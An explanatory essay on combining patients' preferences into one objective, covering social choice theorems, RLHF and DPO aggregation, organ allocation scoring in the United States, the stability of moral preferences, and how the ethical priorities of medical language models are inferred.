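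The Nash product favours balanced gains. Gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 9 and 1 have a higher sum but a product of only 9. The rule also doesn't need patients' scales to share a common unit, because doubling all of one patient's gains doubles every product and leaves the ranking the same.

Median weights limit the influence of extreme answers but can produce absurd results. Suppose one patient cares only about survival, another only about independence and a third only about pain. Each outcome gets a weight of 0 from two of the three patients, so every median is 0. A program using these weights would give the same score to a treatment that improved all three outcomes and one that improved none.

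### What rankings leave out

Majority voting and the Borda count use only rankings, which are fairly easy to collect. But majority voting may not produce a winner. Suppose three patients rank their options, from best to worst, as follows:

- Patient 1: surgery, drugs, monitoring
- Patient 2: drugs, monitoring, surgery
- Patient 3: monitoring, surgery, drugs

Suppose there are three patients. Two prefer surgery to drugs, two prefer drugs to monitoring, and two prefer monitoring to surgery. Whichever option a system recommends, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

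In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based on rankings has some such defect. Suppose a finite number of people rank the same options, with ties allowed, and a rule converts their rankings into a combined one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
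- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

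Arrow's theorem is that if there are more than two options, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Majority voting violates social ordering, and the Borda count violates independence. In a Borda count of four treatments, each patient gives four points to their favourite, then three, two and one to the others. If one patient ranks them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first patient then moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 points and A wins, though no patient has changed how they rank A against B. She can therefore get her favourite by lying, and Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly answered critics who raised this problem by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people.

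A designer can sometimes avoid the problem because patients disagree in a simple way. Suppose an odd number of patients must choose one risk threshold for a ward's sepsis alert, and each likes a threshold less the further it is from her ideal. Majority voting then always produces a ranking, with the median patient's ideal at the top. This is a good reason to use a median when there is only one number to set.

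Patients could also grade each treatment as good, acceptable or poor, and the system could compare median grades. This can satisfy versions of all five conditions, but only if patients mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one patient's "good" is another's "acceptable", an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

Arrow's theorem is so restrictive because rankings don't show how much a preference matters. If Nora prefers surgery and Hugo prefers drugs, their rankings give no reason to favour either of them, even if Nora cares ten times as much. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that measuring strength for each person separately does not escape the impossibility. Escaping it also requires interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that an outcome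 matters more to one person than to another.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi reached a more positive result in 1955 by starting from people's preferences between prospects, which are options with uncertain results. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state his theorem with three conditions:

- Individual rationality: each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
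- Overall rationality: so does the overall ranking of prospects.
- Ex-ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The axioms require a ranking to cover every pair of prospects and contain no cycles. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both members of a pair must not change their order. However good or bad a prospect is, a low enough probability of it must be able to offset that.

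If all three conditions hold, there are positive weights w for which one prospect is better overall exactly when it has a higher expected value of

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first person's utility, and so on. Mongin (1994) describes the overall utility function as affine in the individual ones, which means that it is a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof by dividing fruit between two people, and the same reasoning works for a drug. In a shared toss, a coin decides whether Nora and Hugo both get the drug or neither does. In a split toss, the coin decides which one of them gets it. Each has a 50% chance of the drug in either case, so by ex-ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good overall. By overall rationality, the value V of a toss is the average value of its two results, so

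½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Nora only) + ½V(Hugo only)

If V(neither) is 0, V(both) is the sum of V(Nora only) and V(Hugo only). Anyone who thinks equal outcomes for Nora and Hugo matter in themselves will reject ex-ante Pareto, because the shared toss guarantees equal outcomes and the split toss rules them out.

The theorem is relevant to AI because many programs maximise expected reward and so already satisfy overall rationality. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post, warns that an AI could make a choice that is bad for everyone if its objective is not a weighted sum of individual utilities. For example, suppose a program's reward is the utility of the worst-off patient. It can give two patients a utility of 1 each for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. The program chooses the certain result because its reward is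 then 1 instead of 0, but both patients would prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 5.

Harsanyi's theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not what they are. The unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so we can double Nora's utilities and halve her weight without changing the result. To choose the weights, a designer has to decide how much a gain for Nora counts against a gain for Hugo, which is an interpersonal comparison.

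According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), Harsanyi claimed that his theorem gave utilitarianism a new foundation, but Sen questioned the theorem's relevance to ethics. Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, but utilities derived from people's preferences between gambles also reflect their attitudes to risk, so adding these utilities together doesn't measure welfare alone.

### A fair chance

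The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's approach ignores fairness. Suppose there is only one dose of a drug that would help Nora and Hugo equally. With equal weights, giving it to Nora, giving it to Hugo and tossing a coin all have the same expected total. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. Anyone who agrees has to reject overall rationality, because under expected utility theory a toss between two equally good results can't be better than either one.

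A designer could have the program break ties with a coin toss. But if Nora would benefit even 1% more than Hugo, maximising total benefit would give her the dose every time.

*Social welfare functions and fairness* offers a better reply by including the allocation procedure among the things people have preferences about. Losing a fair toss and being passed over are then different results for Hugo, so the toss can have the higher total. This keeps the weighted sum usable, but the designer has to find out how much patients care about procedures. A survey like the Dutch one can't show this because it covers only the results of treatment.

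### A choice between pain and dependence

The Dutch survey provides an example of how much depends on interpersonal comparisons. Suppose a system must have one default treatment for everyone. Treatment P leaves patients independent but in severe pain, and treatment C leaves them dependent on others but free of pain. The treatments are otherwise the same. The coefficients that Hanewinkel and colleagues report give these utilities:

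| | Smaller group (22.4%) | Larger group (77.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| P: independent, severe pain | −3.029 | −0.623 |
| C: dependent on others, no pain | −1.627 | −0.826 |
| C minus P | +1.402 | −0.203 |

If everyone votes with their group, P wins by 77.6% to 22.4%. But on these figures, the smaller group has a much stronger preference. Multiplying each group's difference by its share of respondents gives C the higher total, 0.314 to 0.158. C also wins narrowly in the model fitted to all respondents together, where severe pain has a coefficient of −0.816 and dependence on others has one of −0.764.

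P also wins the vote because each group is assumed to vote as a bloc. Under the logit model, 55% of the larger group's choices would be for P and 80% of the smaller group's would be for C, so C would win about 53% of all choices. If the variation within each group reflects real disagreement among its members, even a majority vote could favour C.

Adding the coefficients assumes that one unit means the same in both groups, but coefficients also grow when people answer more consistently. Each group's utilities can instead be scaled to the same total range. A group's range is the sum of the gaps between the best and worst levels of all five survey features, which is 10.985 for the smaller group and 4.364 for the larger. Dividing each group's utility difference between P and C by its range and multiplying by the group's share gives 0.036 in favour of P and 0.029 in favour of C, so P wins.

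Other rules can reverse the result again. This example scales utility from 0 for the worst combination of features in the survey to 1 for the best, and assumes that both treatments give six months of life, cause no memory problems and cost society little. The smaller group's utility is 0.41 with P and 0.53 with C, and the larger group's is 0.76 with P and 0.71 with C. Maximin favours C because the worst-off group gets 0.53 instead of 0.41. The Nash product, with each group weighted by its size, also favours C, by 0.668 to 0.660.

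These figures are only an illustration. The gaps are small, and Hanewinkel and colleagues didn't test whether they are statistically significant. But the result is sensitive to how consistently each group answered. If the smaller group's coefficients were about twice as large only because its members answered more consistently, correcting for that would make the two totals equal.

### Putting patients on one scale

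Scaling everyone to the same range isn't neutral, because the result depends on what the survey includes. The smaller group's range is large partly because its members appeared to prefer treatments that cost society more. This result is odd, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Leaving out costs doesn't change the winner here, but it could in a closer case. Equal ranges also reduce the influence of people who care strongly about many things, because each preference becomes a smaller part of their total.

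QALYs use a different common scale, which *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* describes as anchored at death and perfect health. Averaging utilities on this scale assumes that the difference between death and perfect health counts equally for everyone. This assumption is easier to defend as a principle of equal treatment than as a claim about how people feel.

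The principle can still give patients unequal influence over other outcomes. Anna and Ben differed only in where they placed death, yet averaging gives Anna's wish to keep walking about one and a half times the weight of Ben's. Since people don't place death reliably, some of this extra influence could come from measurement error.

No survey can determine the right scale, so designers should calculate the objective with at least two defensible scales to check whether the choice matters. If the same treatment ranks first each time, the comparison problem makes no practical difference. If the top treatment changes, as it does between P and C, the system shouldn't set a default when patients can choose for themselves. When they can't, whoever is responsible for the rule should choose a scale openly and explain why.

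### Averages and majorities

Value sets usually average people's answers, and the average may not match what most people want. *Social tariffs and democratic choice* (Schneider, 2021) looks at the values that 735 people gave to a health state with extreme pain but no other problems, using data from the study behind Britain's 1990s value set. The average was 0.24, but 58% of the respondents would have wanted a higher value. People who considered the state far worse than death pulled the average down.

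Schneider argues that this conflicts with the democratic principle of one person, one vote. He treats value sets as a way to make collective choices, so he sees differences between people's answers as disagreements, not errors that averaging cancels out. The argument is persuasive about very negative values, some of which depend on how researchers handle states worse than death. It is weaker as a general case against averages. If one person would rather die than live in extreme pain and another minds it slightly, there is a reason to give the first person's answer more weight. Schneider also makes his point with only one health state, so the 58% doesn't show how often averages and majorities conflict.

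The median value for the state was 0.43, and no majority wanted a higher or lower number. But medians can conflict with majorities when people compare two states, as in Schneider's example of three people:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Second person | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Third person | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Two of the three people prefer state 1, but state 2 has the higher median and the higher average (0.75 compared with 0.64). With many states to value, there may be no set of numbers that a stable majority supports.

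Schneider therefore explores a system in which people in effect vote on treatments. Each respondent's own values would determine how many QALYs a treatment produces and whether it is worth its cost, and the health service would adopt the treatment if it passed this test for a majority. This would show how many people's values supported each decision, but it would require detailed data on every treatment's results and every respondent's values. Tiny benefits to a small majority could also outweigh large losses to everyone else, as Schneider acknowledges, whereas the mean at least takes those losses into account.

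### Aggregation inside a reward model

Developers of language models also combine people's preferences, often without choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. The usual reward model uses the same logit formula as a discrete choice experiment and fits one set of utilities to all the comparisons, regardless of who made them.

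Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to a Borda count if there are unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. The reward model then ranks each answer by the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer. With only two options, P and C, the winner is whichever gets more of the pooled choices. Under the logit model that is C, with about 53%.

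A Borda count can fail a minority with a lot at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the students who need them.

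The same thing could happen with medical advice. Suppose 80 of 100 patients find a paragraph about paying for home care slightly annoying, a loss of 1 each, while the other 20 gain 10 each. The paragraph raises average utility by 1.2. If the 20 patients gained only 2 each, it would lower average utility by 0.4. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, 80% of comparisons go against the paragraph in both cases, so a reward model can't distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

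Pooling is less harmful when disagreement resembles random noise. If people's departures from the average utility follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers, the reward model generally ranks answers by average utility. These conditions don't hold when patients consistently disagree about the importance of survival and living independently.

People who compare answers have a reason to exaggerate their preferences, as voters do in any Borda count. One patient among thousands could hardly affect the result, but an organised group might.

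As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested the method on comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores with only helpfulness data, 77% with only harmlessness data, and 53% with a mix of the two. A developer of medical chatbots could use a similar measure to find questions on which patients disagree, and have the chatbot ask what the patient wants before it answers.

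### What changes when developers know who answered

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, conclude that when one policy has to serve several types of user, the best target is the average reward across types. Their proof relies on the fact that adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change that type's choices. Shirali and colleagues therefore require the combined ranking to stay the same whatever constants we add. Weighted sums meet this requirement, but maximin and the Nash product don't, because both depend on where each type's zero is. Among weighted sums, the plain average treats people equally.

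This argument is strong when choices are the only evidence. It is weaker when patients have a meaningful zero, such as death or no treatment, because a designer can then use maximin or the Nash product. The proof also doesn't solve the problem of comparing P and C. The model assumes that the same formula links rewards to choices for every type, so people who answer more consistently appear to have stronger preferences. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

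Standard training doesn't maximize average reward. Shirali and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and found that it also follows a Borda count. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO favours medium ones.

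The result can also depend on which answers developers include in the comparisons. To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). Including more examples of one mediocre answer when training a medical chatbot could change which of two better answers it ranks higher.

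In general, no method can recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, but it helps to know which comparisons came from the same person. With two comparisons per person, developers can estimate how much people differ, much as repeated survey questions help separate real disagreement from wavering. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct DPO. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation it brought the policy closer to the best one.

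If every type of user answers every comparison, training can be consistent, which means that it reaches the best policy given enough data. But it becomes less sample-efficient, which means that the program learns less from each comparison. With more than three types, any consistent method of training the policy directly has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree. In medicine, this would waste much of the information about what patients would give up, because their disagreements contain it.

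Shirali and colleagues tested a consistent method by training Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, on comparisons from three simulated types of user who preferred different lengths of text. The trained model agreed with the average reward in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. However, they redrew the simulated answers to each comparison until all three types agreed. Researchers can't do this with real patients, so the test leaves out most of the harm from discarding data.

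A more practical method is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and use the averages to relabel the comparisons. This also uses the disagreements, but it requires more training and storage, and developers need to know each person's type. They could find out with a short questionnaire about outcomes such as survival and independence. Even without one, developers could link answers from the same person by giving each rater an anonymous code.

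## What has been learned from building preferences into organ allocation?

Organ allocation is the fullest test so far of combining many people's preferences into one objective, because the same rule applies to everyone on a waiting list. The United States allocates lungs using a points score with published weights, which anyone can inspect and criticise. Researchers have also tested other rules on simulated patients to see who would gain and who would lose.

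### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors, and a program looks for the swaps that give the most patients a transplant. Several sets of swaps often tie for the most transplants, so the program needs a way to choose between them.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used survey answers to break these ties. They first asked 100 online workers which patient characteristics a kidney allocation policy should consider. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then each compared all 28 possible pairs of eight invented patients. These patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis,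 and had either no other major illness or a skin cancer in remission.

The team used these choices to estimate a score for each type of patient with the Bradley-Terry model, a form of the logit model. The probability that people choose one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a score of 1, the same patient with cancer in remission had 0.236, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission had 0.003. The first two scores imply that people would choose the healthy patient 81% of the time (1 ÷ 1.236). Freedman and colleagues point out that the scores don't imply that saving the healthy patient is four times as important. A slight preference that nearly everyone shares would also produce a large gap between scores.

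The program therefore used the scores only to choose between sets of matches with the same, maximum number of transplants. In five-year simulations, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, patients of the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type. The scores mostly affected pairs that are hard to match because of their blood types, such as those with a type O patient. A rule that only breaks ties can greatly change these patients' chance of a transplant.

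The exact scores hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced them with nearly equal scores in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the program matched each type of patient about as often as before. A designer who uses preferences only to break ties may therefore need only a reliable ranking, which is easier to obtain than reliable weights. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their ranking in a real exchange, because online workers may not represent the public and had no expert advice about, for example, the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

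A fixed ranking also puts the same type of patient first every time, although some respondents disagreed with it. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, instead estimated how weights vary across the population and drew a new set at random whenever a pair joined the exchange. On a scale where 1 is the most preferred of the eight types, the typical recipient ranked 3.24 with this method, 3.66 with fixed scores and 4.06 with no scores. This comparison is biased towards the new method, because the ranks come from the same random weights that the method optimises for. A better argument for the method is that it gives patients of unpopular types some chance of coming first.

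### How the United States scores lung patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets allocation rules in the United States, under the oversight of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). In 2023 the OPTN introduced continuous distribution for lungs, which ranks patients by a weighted sum of points.

To help set the weights, the network used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty published in 1977. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) quotes the official description, in which participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decide which is more important for ranking patients, all else being equal. In Saaty's method, they also say how many times more important it is. Suppose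 someone considers urgency three times as important as survival after the transplant, and survival twice as important as distance. To be consistent, she should consider urgency six times as important as distance. The weights are then 6/9 for urgency, 2/9 for survival and 1/9 for distance. Real answers are rarely so consistent, so the method finds the weights that fit them best.

These questions are simple, but the answers are hard to interpret because the questions don't give amounts. Distance might matter more than urgency if one patient is 1,000 miles further away and the two are almost equally ill, but less if the difference is 50 miles. Anyone can take part in the exercises, so the participants may not be representative.

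According to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024), 702 people completed an exercise to weight the criteria for allocating donor hearts. They gave medical urgency 37.4% of the weight, priority for children 23.7%, priority for people who had donated an organ 14.1%, and biological disadvantage, such as a hard-to-match blood type, 10.8%. Survival after the transplant received 6.2%, waiting time 4.6% and proximity to the donor 3.2%.

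### An emergency change to the weights

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes good early results for lungs, with more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list since the change. But in October 2025, HRSA's preliminary analyses linked the new system to a rise in allocation out of sequence, where lungs go to patients who are not next on the list.

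The next month, the network's board voted to give more weight to placement efficiency, which favours patients close to the donor hospital. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2026) sets out the weights before and after, as percentages of the available points:

| Part of the score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
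| Biological disadvantage (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Priority for children and past living donors | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

A shift of five points can change who comes first. Suppose Lena has 2 of the 10 points for distance and 44 points for everything else, while Omar, who is closer to the donor, has 8 and 37. Under the old weights, Lena leads by 46 to 45. Under the new weights, Lena has 3 points for distance and 41.6 for everything else, while Omar has 12 and 34.9, so he leads by 46.9 to 44.6, even before counting the network's separate change to how it scores distance.

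The board acted to get hospitals and organ procurement organisations to follow the list. It had no new evidence that stakeholders cared more about distance. It used an emergency procedure, so the public could comment only after the vote. Many commenters said the network's lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. However, according to OPTN (2025), the committee had concerns about unintended consequences but voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that raising placement efficiency to 15% and adopting a new distance scale would be the most responsible approach if the board decided it had to act at once.

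The change took effect in May 2026. In June the ISHLT (2026), an international society of heart and lung transplant specialists, strongly opposed it, arguing that too little evidence supported either the policy or the way the board had adopted it. Others feared that more hard-to-match patients would die. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, comments continued into July and the board was due to vote again on whether to make the change permanent.

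Lung allocation has moved to continuous distribution, but heart allocation has not. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* announced a pause in all new work on continuous distribution so that the network could first deal with allocation out of sequence. The network still ranks adult heart patients in 68 tiers based on medical status, blood type and distance, and by waiting time within each tier.

### Asking about results instead of patients

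Zilberstein and colleagues think earlier researchers asked the wrong question in their surveys. A person who chooses between patient A and patient B, or between urgency and distance, is judging the rule for allocating organs. But she may care more about the results, such as how many people die waiting, and not know which rule would produce the results she wants. For example, giving hearts to the sickest patients may not save the most lives, because some of them will not live long after the operation.

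Their participants instead compared two sets of results for the whole system. In one example, option A gave an average of 9.7 extra years of life per heart, and 53.5% of patients who did not get a transplant survived a year on the waiting list. Option B raised these figures to 10.4 years and 67.4%, but 57.2% of patients from disadvantaged areas received a transplant, compared with 62.6% under option A. The screen also gave the differences as numbers of people, such as 692 fewer deaths a year. Participants could choose either option or answer that it was too close to call.

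The program chose each question based on the previous answers. To see how its first phase worked, suppose there were only two outcomes, life years and survival on the waiting list, so that a single weight on life years described a person's preferences. The program would start at 0.5 and offer two options that someone with that weight would like equally. If the person chose the one with more life years, their weight would have to be above 0.5, and the next question would test a higher weight. With six outcomes, each answer rules out part of a larger space of possible weights.

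This phase is quick but can stall before the weights are precise enough, so after 30 questions the program moves to a second phase. The second phase starts with a list of millions of hypothetical results, built so that a person's favourite has its outcomes in the same proportions as her weights. The program picks a few at random, has her rank them through more comparisons, and removes every result on the list that her ranking rules out as the favourite. It repeats this until only a few are left, then asks her to compare those. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that the method reaches any chosen accuracy if the person's weights are fixed and she answers without error.

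Twenty-six people finished, after answering an average of 40 questions each (range 17 to 74). They then answered ten more randomly chosen questions to test the weights. Their weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call". The figure rises to 91.2% if wrong predictions count as correct when the model rated the two options within 0.1 of each other, but this is a generous way to score close decisions.

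Some participants also explained their answers in writing, so the researchers tested whether language models could use the explanations to make better predictions. For the 13 people who gave explanations, the weights predicted 82.3% of answers correctly and the best language model predicted 79.2%. The difference is about four answers in 130, so it shows only that the explanations didn't help much.

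### What the heart study found

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights. The standard deviation measures how far individual weights typically were from that average. They then trained a program to allocate hearts according to the average weights and tested it on records of donors and patients from April to December 2019. They compared it with the current tiers and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

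| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation | Current policy | Most life years | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
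| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| **Total utility** | | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |
| **Share of the best possible** | | | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The weights can be interpreted only with the ranges of the outcomes, which were 5 to 22 life years, 50% to 100% survival on the waiting list, and 0 to 1,000 miles. One more life year per heart was therefore worth about as much as 3.9 percentage points of survival on the waiting list, and 100 fewer miles were worth about as much as two more months of life.

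These weights differ sharply from those in the 2024 exercise, where survival after the transplant received only 6.2%. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Life years gained are the years a patient can expect with a transplant minus those expected without one, so they also reflect urgency. The participants were different too, and the heart study left out priority for children and past donors. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from asking about outcomes.

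The optimised policy did better than the current one on five outcomes, but hearts travelled farther, 731 miles on average instead of 610. Longer journeys raise the risk that a heart will fail or go to waste, since it usually has to reach the patient within four hours. Participants may have treated distance as a minor inconvenience. Distance can matter more in practice, and the board raised the weight on proximity in the lung score to stop organs being allocated out of sequence. A simulation that assumes everyone follows the policy would not show this problem.

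### How much the 95% means

The best possible result in this comparison is what a program could achieve, judged by the participants' average weights, if it knew in advance which hearts and patients would arrive. A score of 95% shows that the program allocates hearts well according to those weights, but not that the weights are right, since a program could score equally well on weights that nobody holds.

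The percentages also depend on where the utility scale starts. If utility is measured from the current policy instead of from zero, the optimised policy achieves 84% of the possible improvement (0.133 ÷ 0.158), and the simple life-years rule, which uses no survey answers, achieves 77%. About nine-tenths of the optimised policy's gain over the current one comes from life years. Using the survey answers mainly adds transplants for disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients.

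The gain in life years is a prediction from statistical models, which estimated how long each patient would live with and without a particular heart. The policies favoured patients with high estimates. Some of those estimates will be too high by chance, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

Survival on the waiting list had the second-largest weight but hardly affected the result, because it was about 87% under every policy. Participants had compared options such as 53.5% and 67.4%. The weighted sum gives a percentage point the same value at any level, but someone might care much more about raising survival from 53% than from 87%.

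The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. They were not a sample of patients, and the published characteristics don't show whether any had needed a transplant. Another 22 people gave up after an average of about eight questions, and the researchers excluded them. If people who found the trade-offs difficult or objectionable were more likely to stop, the average would underrepresent their views. With only 26 participants, the margin of error on each of the two largest weights is roughly 0.07 or 0.08, so either could be the larger in a bigger sample.

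Averaging is only one way to combine weights, and it also hides a lot of disagreement. For patients who are hard to match, the standard deviation of the weights (0.16) is larger than their average (0.10). Since no weight can be negative, a few participants must have cared about these patients far more than most did.

This disagreement matters more for choosing between new policies than for comparing them with the current one. Given the simulated figures, participants would prefer the current tiers only if they gave distance well over twice the weight of life years, and probably few did. But a participant who cared most about hard-to-match patients might accept fewer life years so that more of those patients got a transplant, and a program trained on the average would not offer that trade-off.

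### Do people give the same answer twice?

All these methods assume that people have stable preferences to measure. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order. In the larger of two studies, the 52 people analysed were at least 99% consistent on choices where nearly everyone agreed. On the controversial choices, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time, and only five never changed any answer.

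People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They wavered most when their other answers suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, and models of different people agreed 73% of the time. Models of an imaginary person who always followed the same rule agreed 89% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from the modelling. Even so, a person's answers on one day predicted her answers on another day only slightly better than a different person's answers did.

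*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Some relied increasingly on the characteristic that mattered most to them, while others kept changing the importance they gave to several. A program trained on a person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often when both her answers and the model of her preferences were unstable than when both were stable. For the unstable group, the errors also tended to grow with time since training.

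Some changes of mind reflect further thought and should count. In Keswani and colleagues' interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people reversed their view on whether a patient's dependants should matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A person who gradually focuses on one characteristic may also have worked out what she thinks, or may just be tired. The paper argues that researchers can't tell which from her choices alone, so they also need to ask people why they changed.

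Unstable answers are a particular problem for the method Zilberstein and colleagues used, because its first phase is designed to ask about options that its current estimate rates as equal. As the estimate improves, the participant also finds these options nearly equal, which is when people waver most. A wrong answer can then rule out her true weights. The program allows for small errors, and in simulations with random errors its estimates were about 30% more accurate than those of a rival method that needed about as few questions. That result may not hold for a person whose views shift as she learns about the trade-offs, because her errors aren't random.

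Nobody has yet tested whether people are more consistent about system-wide results than about individual patients. Repeating some of the heart questions a week later would show how many of the wrong predictions came from people answering inconsistently and how many from badly estimated weights. It would also show how much patients' scores would shift as the weights changed from one week to the next. If two patients' scores differ by less than that, the difference is a poor reason to put one ahead of the other, and waiting time or a lottery would be easier to defend.

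## Do medical language models act on what patients say matters?

The American transplant network publishes how much each factor, such as distance, counts in its lung score. No such list exists for a language model, so researchers have to infer its priorities from what it recommends. Those priorities come from the model's training and its instructions. GPT-4, for example, gave opposite advice about growth hormone in different roles.

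### Inferring priorities from choices

One way to do this is to treat the model like a respondent in a discrete choice experiment. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 language models and 25 physicians, each dilemma offering two medically reasonable recommendations. Each recommendation had a score, hidden from the respondents, on each of four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The score was +1 if the recommendation promoted the principle, −1 if it violated it and 0 otherwise.

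Let D be the first recommendation's score on a principle minus the second's. If a model chooses the first recommendation with probability P, its weights w are the numbers that best fit

ln(P / (1 − P)) = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + w₃D₃ + w₄D₄

across all 50 cases, with one term for each principle. Suppose that holding a psychiatric patient against her will promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice, while discharging her promotes autonomy and is neutral on the rest. The differences are +1 for beneficence, +1 for nonmaleficence, −2 for autonomy and −1 for justice. A model that keeps choosing to hold her must give beneficence and nonmaleficence together more weight than justice plus twice the weight of autonomy.

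For 10 of the 12 models, the data ruled out equal weights on the four principles, and most models' weights fell within the range found among the physicians. But the models' answers rarely varied, even in cases that divided the physicians. Each model answered every case ten times, and a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians supported either recommendation.

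This consistency matters because one model can advise a great many patients. People who consulted the 25 physicians would have heard both recommendations, while people who all used the same model would usually hear only one. The consistency isn't a fault in itself, since each physician answered only once and might also have given the same answer ten times.

The estimated weights depend on the labels, which are open to dispute. When eight physicians relabelled the cases, they agreed with the original labels 70% of the time.

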